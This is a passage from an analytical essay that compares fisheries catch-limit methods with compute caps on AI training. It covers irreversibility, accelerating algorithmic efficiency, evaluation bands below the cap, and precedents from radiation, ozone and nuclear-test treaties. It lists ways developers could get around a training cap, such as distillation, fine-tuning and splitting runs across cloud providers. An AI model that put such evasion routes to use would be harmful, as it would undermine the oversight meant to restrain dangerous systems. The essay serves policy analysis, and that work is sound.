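Under the quarterly rule, most of the uncertainty comes from L. The σ for a quarter's progress is only 0.23, and combining it with the 1.40 for L gives 1.42. Even a perfect forecast of progress would barely reduce the buffer, so the regulator would gain more from studying which dangerous capabilities appear at which levels of effective compute. Those studies would have to extrapolate from models below L, since the cap is meant to prevent training any above it. Barnett points out that a government could not prove to others that it had deleted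 every copy of a dangerous model. This is a strong argument for setting P* well below the 0.40 to 0.45 common in American fisheries, at least if L is meant to mark catastrophic danger.

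## How fish stocks and AI training differ

### Errors that cannot be undone

Managers who set a P* of 0.40 can expect to exceed the true limit in about two years out of five. They can tolerate this because most stocks grow back once they cut the catch. In the logistic example, the stock of 350,000 tonnes that lost 9,000 tonnes in a year would regain that amount if managers cut the next catch to about 81,000 tonnes. Edgar and colleagues report that the average stock in their data fell from 50% of its historical maximum in 1980 to 35% in 2006, then rose to 47% by 2017.

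Overfished stocks do not always recover. That rise came from stocks in good condition, while overfished ones stayed low on average. Some depleted stocks barely grow even after fishing is reduced, possibly because too few fish are left to breed successfully. But a stock usually declines for years before it gets that small, so managers have several chances to correct the limit.

A regulator can lower a training cap that turns out to be too high, but the models that developers trained under it remain. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them, including algorithmic progress and the training of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the files of today's largest open models take up about a terabyte. Training also leaves copies on many machines.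 To contain the model, a government would have to monitor how people use even small groups of chips.

Methods that balance errors over many years, such as the P* buffer, are poorly suited to this kind of harm. Suppose that exceeding L, the ceiling on effective compute, even once does lasting damage. With a yearly P* of 0.05 and independent errors, the chance of exceeding L at least once in ten years is 40%. Keeping the ten-year risk at 5% requires a yearly P* of about 0.005, which in the earlier example would lower the first yearly cap from 1.7 × 10²³ to about 7 × 10²² FLOP. A legislature should therefore decide how much risk to accept over the whole life of the cap, then calculate the yearly P* from that.

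*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nearly all machine learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. The paper proposes that an AI system should recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask a human for help. The equivalent for a training cap is an exceptional circumstances clause that pauses large runs when data fall outside the simulated range. Southern bluefin managers kept their catch limit while they reviewed unusual data. That is reasonable for a stock they can protect later, but leaving a training cap unchanged during a review would be a dangerous default.

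Adjustable limits can still work when harm is permanent. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can scale a technology up but never back down. Some of the technology's dangers come to light through scaling and others with time. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to other people. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best worst-case policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator changes as evidence arrives. The cap keeps a company from scaling too fast. A company that goes slower than the cap allows has its own reasons for caution, and in the model its delay never leaves society worse off.

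This result supports a ceiling that starts low and rises only after evidence of safety, so that the regulator can make corrections before the dangerous step. If algorithms improved threefold a year, for example, a regulator could halve the FLOP cap each year and effective compute would still grow by 50% a year. But the proof assumes that the regulator can see the technology's scale and that harm grows smoothly with it. A regulator who can only estimate effective compute may let a developer pass the ceiling by mistake, and a small increase in scale could be very harmful if it produced a single new ability.

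### A trend in one direction

A stock's size fluctuates, but its biology usually changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. The assessments that Edgar and colleagues studied covered 47 years on average. Algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, has no level to return to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

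Such a trend causes the most trouble for multi-year limits and for the practice of repeating last year's limit when data are missing. A schedule of falling caps would deal with a steady trend, but this one may speed up, because AI now helps to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on a general index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported after the company's models had gained 16 points (1.09¹⁶ is about 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the speed-up, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

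Past data would lag behind such an acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that developers build each model before it can help with their research, so the measured rate of progress understates the future rate.

Measuring efficiency every year limits the damage when efficiency gains accelerate. Suppose efficiency tripled last year, and the yearly factor then grows by half each year, to 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1. A regulator who never measures and keeps assuming a factor of 3 would permit 11 times L after three years. One who measures every year and assumes last year's rate will continue would permit 1.5 times L at the end of each year. Analysts should include efficiency gains that accelerate like this when they test a rule by simulation.

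### No early sign that the ceiling is too high

When a catch limit is too high, the survey index falls and the fish in the catch get smaller, usually well before the stock collapses. A harvest control rule depends on such signs. Measurements of effective compute can show that a developer has exceeded L, but not that L itself is too high. Years without a disaster are only weak evidence that L is low enough. If 30 models near the ceiling cause no catastrophe, the risk could still be almost 10% per model, at 95% confidence and assuming equal, independent risks.

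A weak version of a dangerous ability in a smaller model would be a better warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that an international authority evaluate models just below the agreement's cap, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Fisheries scientists similarly survey young fish before the fleet can catch them. If these models showed a jump in efficiency and waiting posed a security risk, the authority's head could lower the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the leading member states approved it.

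Monitoring this band would measure efficiency better than danger. A new dangerous ability would probably appear first near the top of the band, and testing smaller models would reveal it early only if they showed a harmless version of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that scores depend on the tools and computation a tester allows, so a reassuring score may understate what a model can do. A regulator who relied on such scores could repeat the mistake made with northern cod, which was to trust an index that changed too late.

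### Developers respond to the cap

Fishers, unlike fish, respond to a harvest control rule. A training cap resembles a limit on days at sea, which FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, calls an input control. A report from NAFO, which manages fisheries in the Northwest Atlantic, describes how fleets can get around a limit on fishing days by working longer hours, searching more widely and using support vessels.

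*Technological development in fisheries management* estimates that new technology raises a vessel's catching power by an average of 3.2% a year, and says that managers often ignore the increase. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly have proposed an equation for estimating this increase, according to the University of British Columbia. At 3.2% a year, catching power doubles in 22 years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles in under eight months, about 35 times as fast.

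Developers can also gain capability without a large new training run, and Ansari lists several ways:

- Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation of its original training.
- A model can compute for longer on each answer.
- A small model can learn from the answers of a large one, which is called distillation.
- A developer can split a run among several cloud companies. A RAND analysis that Ansari cites found that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could pass as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP.

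A cap would partly block distillation, because it would also ban training new large models to distill from. But between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed by mid-2025, so Scher and colleagues would limit further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP.

Simulation tests are less reliable when people can invent ways around the rule being tested. Analysts can simulate a fleet that exceeds its catch limit by 10%, but they can't anticipate every technique that AI developers might discover under a training cap.

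A cap could also slow progress in algorithms, since some gains grow with the size of the training run. The Transformer's 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM, for example, rose to 29-fold when Gundlach and colleagues compared them at a lower loss. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of such dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If a cap holds training compute (T) at 100, raising algorithmic efficiency (A) from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing.

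Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much computation researchers have for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, they project that AI will complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 rather than 2029.

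Cunningham and colleagues' model supports limiting a company's total computation more strongly than capping single runs. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company under a cap on single runs could keep buying chips and run more experiments below the cap.

Many discoveries would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue, nine needed negligible computation. The original Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the cap. The computation required for the other 27 innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median will reach the cap by 2028. A cap may therefore slow research more in future, but a regulator should not assume a slowdown until measurements show one.

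Besides restricting research, Scher and colleagues would let monitored runs use only methods on an approved list. Fishing rules that ban certain kinds of gear are a precedent. But an inspector can measure the mesh of a net, whereas a new training method can be hard to spot because it may be only a few lines of code.

### No record of past disasters

Biologists can base Blim on what happened to real stocks. Edgar and colleagues note that reproduction most often begins to suffer at about 20% of the unfished biomass, so managers of a poorly known stock can use that value. No AI model has caused the kind of catastrophe a ceiling would aim to prevent, so there are no past cases to draw on. The P* formula is much less meaningful for AI because the σ for L would measure disagreement between people instead of the error of past estimates.

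One solution is to set L near a level that seems safe so far. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because it is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used to train V3, which was close to the state of the art. ICES reasoned similarly when it based the mackerel Blim on years when a fairly small stock still produced many young. A limit set this way is a defensible starting point, but the regulator still doesn't know how far above it the danger begins. People may also find harmful new uses for models that once seemed safe. A legislature could therefore treat L as provisional and monitor developers more closely, as the UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires for poorly known stocks.

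### Different aims

Fisheries managers want the largest catch that can last, while a training cap is meant to keep AI below a certain level. The cap has no equivalent of MSY, and simulations cannot rank caps by the average catch they allow, as they can with catch limits. A strict cap gives up the benefits that more capable models would have brought, and the legislature has to weigh that loss when it chooses L. The US limit on accidental deaths of marine mammals is a closer match than a catch limit, because fishers aren't trying to catch the dolphins and the rule restricts only the harm.

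Catch limits have to be shared, since each fish one boat lands leaves fewer for the others. A training cap applies to each run separately, so ten developers can all train up to it. That avoids quota disputes like the one over mackerel, but it makes full compliance more important. A country with 5% of the catch that ignores its quota does limited damage to a stock, whereas one developer that ignores a training cap could cause all the harm the cap is meant to prevent. Fisheries managers can also deduct an overrun from next year's limit, but a developer can't make up for a dangerous model by training a smaller one later.

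### Rules from other fields

Some other regimes fit parts of the problem better. Radiation limits restrict a harm instead of sharing out a resource, and employers must also keep doses as low as they reasonably can. But the risk estimates behind those limits come largely from survivors of the atomic bombings, and AI has no comparable record. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, governments can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds every member without a new treaty, which would suit a cap that has to keep falling. Carbon budgets make the accepted risk explicit. The UN climate panel's 2021 report estimated that emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 would leave an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, and that 300 billion would leave an 83% chance. But a carbon budget covers all countries' combined emissions, while a training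 cap applies to one model at a time. The closest precedent in that respect is the 1974 treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. But a kiloton is the same amount of energy every year, so the two governments never had to lower the limit to keep it equally strict.
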